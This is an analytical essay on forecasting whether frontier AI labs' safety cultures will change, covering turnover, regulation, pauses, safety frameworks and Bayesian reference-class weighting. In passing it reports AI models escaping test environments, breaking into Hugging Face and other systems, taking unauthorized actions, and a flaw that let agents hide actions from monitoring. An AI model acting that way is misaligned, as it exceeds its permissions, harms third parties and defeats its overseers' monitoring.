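The model is a simulation, so it shows what could happen under its assumptions, not what happened at real companies. It also assumes that management knows what culture it wants and keeps wanting it. If Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, a workforce of newcomers would probably adopt the new culture faster than a workforce of veterans. Fast hiring can thus help leaders preserve a culture or replace it, so it fails the test of working in the same direction everywhere. In a follow-up, *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison let every member influence every other, with the strength of each tie depending on how similar the two people are. If similar people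 influence each other more, a large group of newcomers might learn mainly from one another.

The labs seem to lose people at different rates. According to TechRepublic, the venture capital firm SignalFire studied people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80% were still at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the rates were constant, about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% left each year. The Stanford startups lost 13% of all staff a year, so none of the labs looks extreme, though recent hires and whole workforces aren't strictly comparable.

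SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. That suggests Anthropic was the more attractive employer in May 2025, but it may not be once its employees can sell their shares. The figures predate the departures of Google's AI leaders in August 2026.

Using departures to predict cultural change is partly circular because they are also one of the four outcomes. In the Stanford data, people seem to have left because the blueprint had changed, so the change may already have happened by the time turnover rises.

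### Regulation, visible harm and close rivals

Outside regulation has the best before-and-after evidence of any feature. Journals reported unsuccessful antidepressant trials more accurately after trial registration began, and federal rules helped stop plutonium work at Los Alamos. The rules affected the specific conduct they covered, but both cases are weaker evidence about the rest of the culture. Forecasters can't currently use regulation to distinguish between the main American labs, because none needs approval before releasing a model and the other rules they face are largely the same.

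How soon people can see harm also seems to matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries. Organizations can come to accept a degraded state as normal if it has no immediate visible consequences, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. When an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, its risk department changed the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

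Boeing changed its engineering organization after two highly visible crashes, while the danger of Vioxx took years to become clear. Both cases suggest that organizations are slower to change when the harm they cause is hidden, but people study these cases because they ended badly. To estimate the effect of hidden harm, we would also need to count the organizations that ignored similar warnings and suffered no disaster. The AI labs probably don't differ much in how visible their harms are, because they sell similar products.

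Close rivals give organizations a reason to hurry. Airbus's success pushed Boeing to launch the 737 MAX, and ChatGPT pushed Google to merge its research groups. Governments can also create this pressure, so a forecaster who looks only at market competition would miss some cases. Kroll and colleagues describe how the US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and how Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl.

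All the leading labs have close rivals, so this feature doesn't distinguish them either. It could still become more important over time. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A lab that believes this will find delays harder to accept.

### Comparing and ranking the features

The table gives typical cases. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

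| Organization | Control | Main source of money | Yearly departures | Largest customer | Approval before release | Harm visible | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | Often a founder | Investors | 13% | Varies | Usually no | Varies | Close |
| Corporate laboratories | Parent company | Parent company | – | Parent company | Usually no | Varies | Varies |
| National laboratories | Government and contractor | Government | – | Government | For hazardous work | Accidents quickly | Few |
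| Defense contractors | Shareholders | Government | – | Government | Usually yes | Accidents quickly | Few |
| Drug companies | Shareholders | Drug sales | – | Varies | Yes | Often slowly | Limited by patents |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | Investors and customers | 18% | – | No | Mixed | Close |
| Anthropic | Founders and trust | Investors and customers | 11% | 5–10% of revenue | No | Mixed | Close |
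| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's profits | 12% | Google | No | Mixed | Close |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Advertising | 20% | Meta | No | Mixed | Close |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | SpaceX and investors | – | Perhaps soon Anthropic | No | Mixed | Close |

The last three columns have the same values for every lab. They may help a forecaster decide whether labs are more like drug companies or startups, but not whether Anthropic will change more than OpenAI.

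By strength of evidence, the features rank roughly as follows:

1. **Control** predicts change in two sets of startup data, and the labs differ on it. Meta shows that the direction depends on what the person in control wants.
2. **Outside regulation** has changed specific conduct in a consistent direction, but it doesn't separate the labs.
3. **The source of money** probably matters, though it usually changes at the same time as control.
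4. **Entry and exit** go together with cultural change, but departures may be its result.
5. **Close rivals** appear in many accounts of hurried decisions, with no good comparison group.
6. **Customer concentration** has a plausible effect on military terms and little evidence beyond that.
7. **Visibility of harm** rests almost entirely on disasters.

The first two features rank highest because researchers have counted outcomes for them. Putting control ahead of regulation is a judgment, and it would be wrong for a forecaster who mainly wants to know what a new licensing law would do. The order of the other five is also a judgment, and someone who gives more weight to the Challenger and Vioxx cases could reasonably move visibility of harm up two or three places.

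### Why the features don't simply add up

Giving each feature a number of points and adding them would be a mistake. In July 2026 Kroll and colleagues warned against a similar one, treating a safety culture as a component that an organization can install with predictable effects. They follow the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticized engineers for thinking of culture as something like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions.

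For example, a culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one. Whether this prevents a disaster depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which a participant had to play devil's advocate. The objections had little effect when the other participants knew that raising them was part of a procedure.

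The same feature can therefore have a large effect at one lab and none at another. OpenAI's safety committee may be decisive if the Foundation's directors are willing to lose money, and nearly irrelevant if they aren't. Founder control at Anthropic may protect safety staff from shareholders, but it would make those staff easier to overrule if the founders came to see them as an obstacle.

It is more reasonable to conclude from this warning that features change the odds by amounts that depend on one another than that forecasting from features is impossible. Kroll and colleagues still draw general lessons from aviation, banking and nuclear power, and they recommend giving critics independence and protection from retaliation. A forecaster who wants to know whether safety staff can delay a release would learn more from how often they have asked for a delay and got one than from their place on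 an organization chart.

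## What so few labs can show

Nobody outside the labs knows how often safety staff have asked for a delay and got one. Outsiders do have a public record of promises, departures and pauses, much of it from 2026. The table gives the main entries for five labs up to early December 2026, and a dash marks a gap.

| Lab | Publication | Safety staff's power to delay | Who leaves and stays | Costly commitments |
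|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most safety work unpublished in 2025 | Halted GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns | Both leaders of its superalignment team left in 2024 | Disbanded that team within a year of promising it computing power |
| Anthropic | Publishes risk reports, partly redacted | Has held back models, but unclear who could insist on it | A researcher resigned in protest; over 100 staff moving to safety and security | Dropped its pause pledge; kept its limits on military use |
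| Google DeepMind | Six-month wait for some papers | – | Several AI leaders left in 2026 | Dropped its exclusion of weapons work |
| Meta | Still releases some open models | – | Cut its original research laboratory | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | – | – | Released Grok 4 without a promised report |

Most of the gaps are at Meta and SpaceXAI. A lab that reveals little can look more stable than it is, so a forecaster shouldn't read an empty cell as "no change".

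### Pauses and broken promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

OpenAI's more recent record looks different. In August 2026 it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The next month a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic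 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, reasoning that less careful developers would move ahead if it stopped alone. Yet that summer it did much of what the pledge had required. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

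On 30 November Anthropic announced another delay, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The staffing evidence at Anthropic is just as mixed. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The larger group is only about 2% of its workforce, though the senior leaders in it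 may have disproportionate influence.

These events are evidence of change, but not all in the same direction. OpenAI disbanded a safety team and two years later stopped a launch because its researchers were worried. The forecasting question counts change in either direction, so a lab that became more careful and one that became less careful can produce the same result.

### Grading the documents

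Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared more developers by scoring 12 safety frameworks, the documents that explain how companies will manage catastrophic risks. One group of criteria covered risk culture, meaning the example leaders set, how aware staff are of risks and whether they feel able to speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on these criteria. NVIDIA scored 75%, and Anthropic and xAI scored 50%.

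These scores measure what companies put in their documents rather than how they behave. xAI got one of the best marks for risk culture, even though it had released Grok 4 without the model card (a report on the model's test results) that it had promised in its framework. The draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

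Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write good policies but don't follow them, and underrate companies that do more than they write down. They scored Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 rewrite. Because they keep their method fixed, they could score later versions and show whether the written promises have weakened. That would help with the commitments indicator, but it would reveal little about habits inside the companies.

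### Four labs out of five

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably meet the test of marked change on two indicators in the past five years, since each withdrew a commitment and lost senior people. Anthropic and Meta are arguable cases. Anthropic's second change would have to be its large intake of new staff, and Meta's would have to be in publication, where the evidence is mixed. SpaceXAI broke one promise, but there are too many gaps in the evidence to count it as changed. On a generous reading, then, four of the five labs have changed.

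Suppose that is right, and that the forecaster began by treating every rate of change from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The best estimate of the rate is then (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, which comes from adding one imaginary lab that changed and one that didn't to the five real ones. The plausible rates follow a Beta(5,2) distribution, with 95% of the probability between 36% and 96%. The range is wide because there are only five labs. If the two arguable cases, Anthropic and Meta, were both counted as unchanged, the estimate would drop to 43%.

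### Why five labs count as fewer

The calculation assumes that the labs' outcomes are independent. If the labs tend to change together, the second and third add less information than the first. The statistician Leslie Kish gave survey researchers a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same neighborhood give similar answers. With *n* labs and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the effective number of labs is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

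A correlation of 0 means one lab's outcome provides no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means they always match. If half of all labs change and the correlation is 0.5, learning that one lab has changed raises the chance for another from 50% to 75%.

| Correlation between labs | Five labs count as | Ten labs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
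| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand labs would count as no more than two independent ones. If we scale the four changed labs and one unchanged lab down proportionally to a total of 1.7, the estimated rate falls to 64% and the 95% range widens to 17% to 97%. That range includes the central estimate from every reference class, so at this correlation we can't tell from the labs' own record which class is right.

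Nobody has measured the correlation, and five labs are too few to estimate it from. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the true correlation is well above zero.

The labs share people. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026), and researchers still move between the labs. Practices also spread through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

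Amodei has a motive to believe this, because it supports his case for building advanced AI in order to improve the industry. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem like a good cultural fit, and that a rival may then copy something few of them care about. Whether or not the candidates are sincere, the rival's change wouldn't be independent of Anthropic's.

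The labs' policies also refer to one another, so one careless lab could lead others to loosen their standards. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

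The labs also face the same shocks. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had broken into the startup Hugging Face. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. Google's had happened in May, but it disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked, KTVU reports. A forecaster who counted each lab's response as a separate case would overstate the evidence, because the four labs were responding to much the same events.

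Rivalry could instead make labs less alike. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to run a lab differently, and a lab known for caution might leave its competitors with the recruits who care most about speed. If a change at one lab made the opposite change more likely at others, the correlation between labs could even be negative. The two companies disagreed in June 2026, when Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development and OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

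By the end of November, however, the labs had moved closer together. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published an essay proposing that labs show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That suggests the labs would imitate one another even more if they could see more of each other's safety standards.

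### Sixteen possible kinds of lab

A forecaster can learn little about which features matter by comparing only five labs. Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, and five labs can cover at most five of them. With the features below, the labs cover only four combinations.

| Lab | Part of a larger company | Public can buy its shares or its parent's | Mission-based body picks most directors | One person holds most votes |
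|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in only one column of the table, and so do Google DeepMind and Meta. If Anthropic changed over the next five years and OpenAI didn't, the comparison wouldn't show whether the stock market listing was the cause, because the two labs also differ in size, customers, founders' beliefs and much else that the table leaves out. With one lab on each side, any of those differences would explain the result equally well.

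The labs that are part of a larger company are also the ones that lack a mission-based body, so data from these five labs cannot separate the effects of those two features. Adding a fifth feature would double the number of combinations to 32 without adding any labs.

### Labs that drop out

A lab that slows down too much stops being a frontier lab and leaves the sample. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that even six weeks is a substantial delay, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and at most a year ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a lab that paused alone for a year could lose its place at the frontier.

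Suppose ten labs start at the frontier and five of them become more cautious. Three of the cautious labs and one of the others then fall behind, leaving six labs, two of them cautious. A forecaster who looked only at those six would conclude that a third of labs had become more cautious, when half had. These numbers are invented, but a similar bias affects the reference class of defense contractors, where a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms usually drops out of the class.

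Labs also drop out for reasons unrelated to caution. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff. Inflection still signed the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul that May, but it never published the framework it had promised. A study that left Inflection out because it no longer trains frontier models would miss both its loss of staff and its broken promise.

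The remedy is to set the list of labs at the start and follow all of them until 2031, including any that fall behind, merge or close. The Stanford researchers did part of this with startups. They recorded failures but stopped following companies that were acquired.

Adding Chinese developers and the French company Mistral would help somewhat. They share fewer founders and staff with the American labs, so each should provide more independent evidence than another American lab would. If three such developers joined the five labs, each with a correlation of 0.2 with every other lab, the eight would count as about 2.5 labs. With the 0.5 correlation used for the American labs, the eight would count as only about 1.8.

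But the additional labs are harder to compare. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and did not publish a framework, so it broke its promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, so they had no such promise to break. They also work under a different government, which may matter more than any feature in the table. They would be more useful for testing whether a pattern holds outside the United States than for predicting what Google DeepMind will do next.

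### Learning more from each lab

If we can't find more labs, we can observe each one more often. Comparing a lab with its own past keeps many things constant, such as its founders and its history. For example, we can compare Anthropic before and after its stock market listing. Its summer pause, before the listing, followed security incidents. Its November delay came 11 days after its shares began trading, with no such incident beforehand. If public shareholders had quickly made the company less willing to delay, we would not have expected it to delay without an incident so soon after listing.

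Investors didn't punish the November delay either, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. This is only a small reason to lower the inside view's 90% chance that a delay would cost Anthropic a great deal, because a share price also reflects the day's other news and what investors had already expected. Amodei described recent delays in launching models as costly, according to Scripps News.

Repeated observations can also depend on one another. OpenAI's two pauses are closer to one observation than to two, because both came after agents got out of their test environments and, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* points out, they came within three months of each other.

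**Process tracing** uses evidence about how a decision was made to choose between explanations for it. There are at least two possible explanations for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety staff at OpenAI may have the power to delay a release, or executives may have stopped the launch themselves because they feared another scandal after the attack on Hugging Face. The news that researchers had voiced concerns is consistent with both explanations.

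In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified such evidence by how much passing a test strengthens an explanation and how much failing it weakens the explanation. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing adds little support. The first explanation passes one such test, because the researchers raised their concerns before the decision. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, though not finding one weakens it only slightly. Here it might be an internal record showing that product leaders wanted to launch and that safety staff refused and were not overruled.

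Suppose a forecaster gives the first explanation a 40% chance. If it is true, there is only a 30% chance that such a record will become public, since companies rarely release them. If it is false, the chance is 3%, because someone might misread an ordinary disagreement as a refusal.

| Result of the search | Calculation | Chance that safety staff have the power |
|---|---|---|
| Record found | 0.4 × 0.30 / (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.03) | 87% |
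| No record found | 0.4 × 0.70 / (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.97) | 32% |

One document from one lab could therefore change the forecast for OpenAI more than another lab's entire public record. But the percentages are guesses, and someone who wants to believe in OpenAI's safety staff could choose more favorable ones, so forecasters should write theirs down before looking for the document. Even a clear result would apply only to OpenAI and the kind of decision it concerned.

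Forecasters can also record predictions about the labs in advance. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by the middle of that month. Small questions like these can help forecasters compare two views of the labs. If an event has an 80% chance under one view and a 40% chance under another, and it happens, that favors the first view by two to one. Five such results would favor it by 32 to one if they were independent.

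Anthropic already keeps a record of this kind about itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all outside participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people who find such weaknesses. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October.

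The archive also includes goals that Anthropic has meaningfully modified, so outsiders can look for promises it has narrowed. But Anthropic itself judges whether it met its goals, and nobody can check whether "moderate confidence" was well calibrated without knowing what percentage Anthropic meant.

Outside auditors could supply facts that a careful reader of public documents would miss. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors access to governance records and staff interviews, with periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture. An auditor with that access could count how often safety staff had asked for a delay and record what happened next. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the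 two highest aren't yet feasible.

The first reviews from inside the labs show what auditors can find and the limits of what they know. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

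Mowshowitz also argues that companies could game the risk reports auditors would read. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law while keeping its own policy alongside it. Gaming the reports would be harder if auditors also interviewed staff. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its methods will probably miss the same things at both.

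## Combining several reference classes in one forecast

The labs' own record can't yet show which reference class is right, so a forecaster who picks a single class may pick badly. Another option is to consult several classes, as David Manheim advises, and combine them using similarity weights. These are numbers that set how much each past case or class counts, based on how closely it resembles the labs.

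Choosing a reference class is hard even for films. Conversable Economist's *reference class forecasting an origin story from daniel kahneman* (2023) quotes Kahneman asking whether a director's next film belongs with the director's own films or with similar films. One of the few experiments on similarity weights is also about films.

### Four ways to use past cases

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) compares several ways of forecasting from past cases. *Michael Mauboussin* (Hopkins, 2018) sets out the options while summarizing a paper by Mauboussin, an investment strategist.

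| Method | Past cases used | How much each counts |
|---|---|---|
| Single analogy | One, from memory | The one case decides everything |
| Case-based decision theory | A few, usually from memory | More if similar |
| Reference class forecasting | Many | All equally |
| Similarity-based forecasting | Many | More if similar |

Equal weights can waste information. For example, about two-thirds of mergers fail to create value for the buyer, but buyers do better when they pay in cash, offer only a small premium and buy something that fits their existing business. Someone forecasting a merger of that kind should give similar deals more weight than other mergers.

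In similarity-based forecasting, the forecast is the average of past outcomes weighted by similarity. If past case *i* had outcome *xᵢ* and similarity *sᵢ*, then:

forecast = (*s₁x₁* + *s₂x₂* + … + *sₙxₙ*) / (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*)

Suppose a new film has a similarity score of 8 to a film that earned $100 million and a score of 2 to a film that earned $20 million (the numbers are invented). The similarity-weighted forecast is (8 × 100 + 2 × 20)/10, or $84 million, while equal weights would give $60 million. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if an organization changed and 0 if it didn't, so the weighted average is a probability. A forecaster who weights whole classes instead of individual cases can average the classes' base rates in the same way.

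### Private equity and films

Lovallo and colleagues first tested private-equity investors, who buy companies to resell at a profit. Forecasts based on a whole reference class of deals did better than forecasts based on a few deals the investor already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise, without saying whether it was part of this study. A group at a private-equity company worked through the steps one of its current investments would take to meet its targets, and expected a median return of about 50%. The group then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the closest category. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, citing David Epstein's book *Range*, describes a smaller gap, in which professionals forecast returns 50% higher for their own deals than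 for similar outside deals. They promptly lowered their forecasts when they learned this. Neither account reports how the investments turned out, so they show that the investors were optimistic compared with the past, but not how wrong they were.

The film test comes closer to the problem of weighting classes. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that it covered 19 wide-release films. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other features, and rated its similarity to earlier releases. The researchers then forecast each film's revenue by averaging the earlier films' revenues, giving more weight to the more similar films. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, which fits a formula to past data. They were particularly good at identifying films that would earn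 little.

Courtney and colleagues don't define "twice as accurate", but it presumably means that the errors were half as large. Two of them had also run the study, and 19 films is a small sample. The abstract of the 2012 paper claims only that similarity-based forecasting beat regression models. McKinsey Quarterly claims more boldly that using the correct reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70%, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know which class is correct.

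Film revenue is also very different from organizational culture. A film's revenue is a single number known soon after release, and there are many earlier films to compare. Finding out whether a lab has changed markedly takes five years and involves judgment even then. The raters also had an advantage because they were the kind of people who buy tickets. If two films seem alike to moviegoers, the same people will probably see both. There is no comparable reason to expect two organizations to change in the same way because they look alike to outsiders. Even for company finances, *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) leaves open which quantities suit this kind of forecast.

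Courtney and colleagues would still recommend comparing many cases here, because they favor it when people don't know which factors produce an outcome. Anyone forecasting a lab's culture is roughly in that position.

### Structured analogies

Conflicts between people and organizations are a closer match for culture than film revenue is. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, and disguised the conflicts that had already happened.

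Some experts simply made a prediction. Others listed similar past cases, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the options. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and forecast the outcome of the case with the highest rating. For the takeover, one expert listed a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), so the researchers used the outcome of the bank takeover.

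| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Each expert's closest case | 46% |
| Closest case, from experts who listed at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| All cases pooled, by four different rules | 39–40% |

The method improved accuracy in seven of the eight conflicts, but by different amounts. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% for the dam but only from 0% to 8% for the takeover, and it fell from 73% to 57% for the nurses. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. The method also works only for experts who can think of a similar case. Green and Armstrong found that experts with five or more years in conflict management did no better than those with less experience.

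Listing several cases seems to guard against stopping at a convenient one. Green and Armstrong recall that when American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied only on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

The last row of the table is some evidence against combining classes. One of the four pooling rules chose the outcome with the highest total similarity rating, which is about as close as the study came to a similarity-weighted average. It was right 39% of the time, less often than the closest case alone. This result suggests that a forecaster who thinks startups are the class most like OpenAI should use only startups.

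But Green and Armstrong scored each forecast as right or wrong. Pooling may work better for probabilities, such as a 60% chance that a lab changes, because it avoids extreme ones, though neither study tested this. Weighting the five classes is therefore a reasonable hedge against choosing the wrong one, but there is no good evidence that it is more accurate.

### A worked example

Every weight and chance in this table is invented. The chances are higher than the estimates from the five classes to make the steps easier to follow.

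| Class | Weight | Chance of marked change | Weight × chance | Weight after one lab changes | New weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.455 | 0.364 |
| Corporate laboratories | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| National laboratories | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| Defense contractors | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| Pharmaceutical firms | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.203 | 0.102 |
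| Total | 1.00 | | 0.615 | 1.00 | 0.650 |

The weights add up to 1, so the forecast is the sum of the fourth column, 0.615. With equal weights of 0.2, it would be 0.56.

Suppose one lab changes markedly. This is evidence that labs behave like startups, the class with the highest chance of change. By Bayes' rule, each class's new weight is its old weight times its chance of change, divided by the overall forecast. For startups that is 0.35 × 0.8 / 0.615, or about 0.46. Averaging the classes' chances of change using the new weights gives a forecast of about 0.65 for a second, similar lab. If the first lab had not changed, the startup weight would have fallen to 0.18 and the forecast for the second lab to 0.56.

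Bayes' rule requires each weight to be the probability that a class is the right guide to the labs, rather than a rating of how similar the class is to them. Someone who rates startups as the closest match may still doubt that startups are the best guide, and should adjust the weights before using the rule.

If the labs were not independent, the first lab's change would shift the class weights less. If a scandal would have forced that lab to change whichever class it resembled, its change is not evidence about which class is right, and the weights should stay where they were. The forecast for the second lab might still rise, but only because the same scandal could affect it too.

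The difference is larger when several labs change. If all five changed and their outcomes were independent, the startup weight would rise to 0.81 and the forecast for another such lab to 0.75. But at a correlation of 0.5, the five labs count as about 1.7 independent labs. A rough correction is to raise each class's chance of change to the power 1.7 instead of 5, multiply the result by the class's old weight, and rescale the new weights to add up to 1. The startup weight then rises only to 0.53, and the forecast to 0.67.

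### When the weights matter

Moving weight from one class to another changes the forecast by the weight moved times the difference between their base rates. In the example, moving 0.1 from national laboratories to startups adds 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4), or four percentage points. Moving it from defense contractors to pharmaceutical firms adds nothing, because both have a base rate of 50%, so this forecast doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is more like Lockheed or Merck.

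The estimates from the five classes are closer together than the invented ones. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they were 45% for startups, 30% each for corporate and national laboratories, and 25% each for defense contractors and pharmaceutical firms without binding review. The forecast is 33.5% with the example's weights and 31% with equal weights. Any other choice of weights would also give a forecast between 25% and 45%.

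The classes may still give different forecasts for a single indicator. The next table splits each class's forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic into rough chances of marked change on each indicator, assuming no licensing law and no government takeover. If the indicators moved independently, the chances in each column would combine to give roughly that class's overall forecast.

| Indicator | Startups | Corporate | National | Defense | Pharmaceutical | Spread in points |
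|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 25% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| Safety staff's power to delay | 30% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 15 |
| Who leaves and stays | 60% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 45 |
| Costly commitments | 30% | 25% | 30% | 45% | 20% | 25 |

These are judgments, and only a few are supported by counted outcomes, mainly those for startup staffing and for publication by corporate laboratories and drug companies. Staffing has by far the widest spread. Early employees often leave startups as they grow or go public, while most of the weapons scientists stayed through years of turmoil. The example's weights give a 36% chance of marked change in staffing, and equal weights give 30%. For safety staff's power to delay a release, the two figures are 23% and 22%, so the weights for that indicator are hardly worth arguing about.

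The publication row understates the disagreement, because it counts change in either direction. Drug companies began to report bad results more accurately, while the corporate laboratories published less. If the question were whether labs will publish less, the pharmaceutical figure might be 5% instead of 45%, and the spread would widen to about 30 points.

A licensing law would have a larger effect. If labs needed approval before each release, the pharmaceutical figure for safety staff's power might rise to 80%, and that row would have the widest spread. The choice of weights would then matter a great deal, but it would also be easier because drug companies would be the closest match.

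### Choosing weights to suit the conclusion

Anyone who knows the base rates can choose weights that give the answer they prefer. In the invented example, they could get any forecast from 0.4 to 0.8. Hopkins reports that stock analysts who want to argue that a stock is cheap similarly compare it with companies that have high valuations. Courtney and colleagues warn that executives tend to fixate on any past case that supports what they already want to do.

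The obvious remedy is to write down the weights and the combining rule before looking at the outcomes, and then stick to both. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts made 22 forecasts that contradicted their own past cases, and 25% of those forecasts were correct. The fixed rule, applied to the same cases, would have been correct 45% of the time.

Using several raters also helps, especially if they don't know what their ratings imply. The moviegoers rated only similarity, and the researchers made the revenue forecasts. Raters of AI labs could likewise read descriptions of unnamed organizations. The descriptions would cover features that seem to predict change, such as who controls the organization, but leave out what happened to it later. Green and Armstrong suggest using at least five experts, each working alone, because discussion took longer and did not improve accuracy. Their advice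 is for experts who supply their own past cases, but five seems a sensible minimum for raters too.

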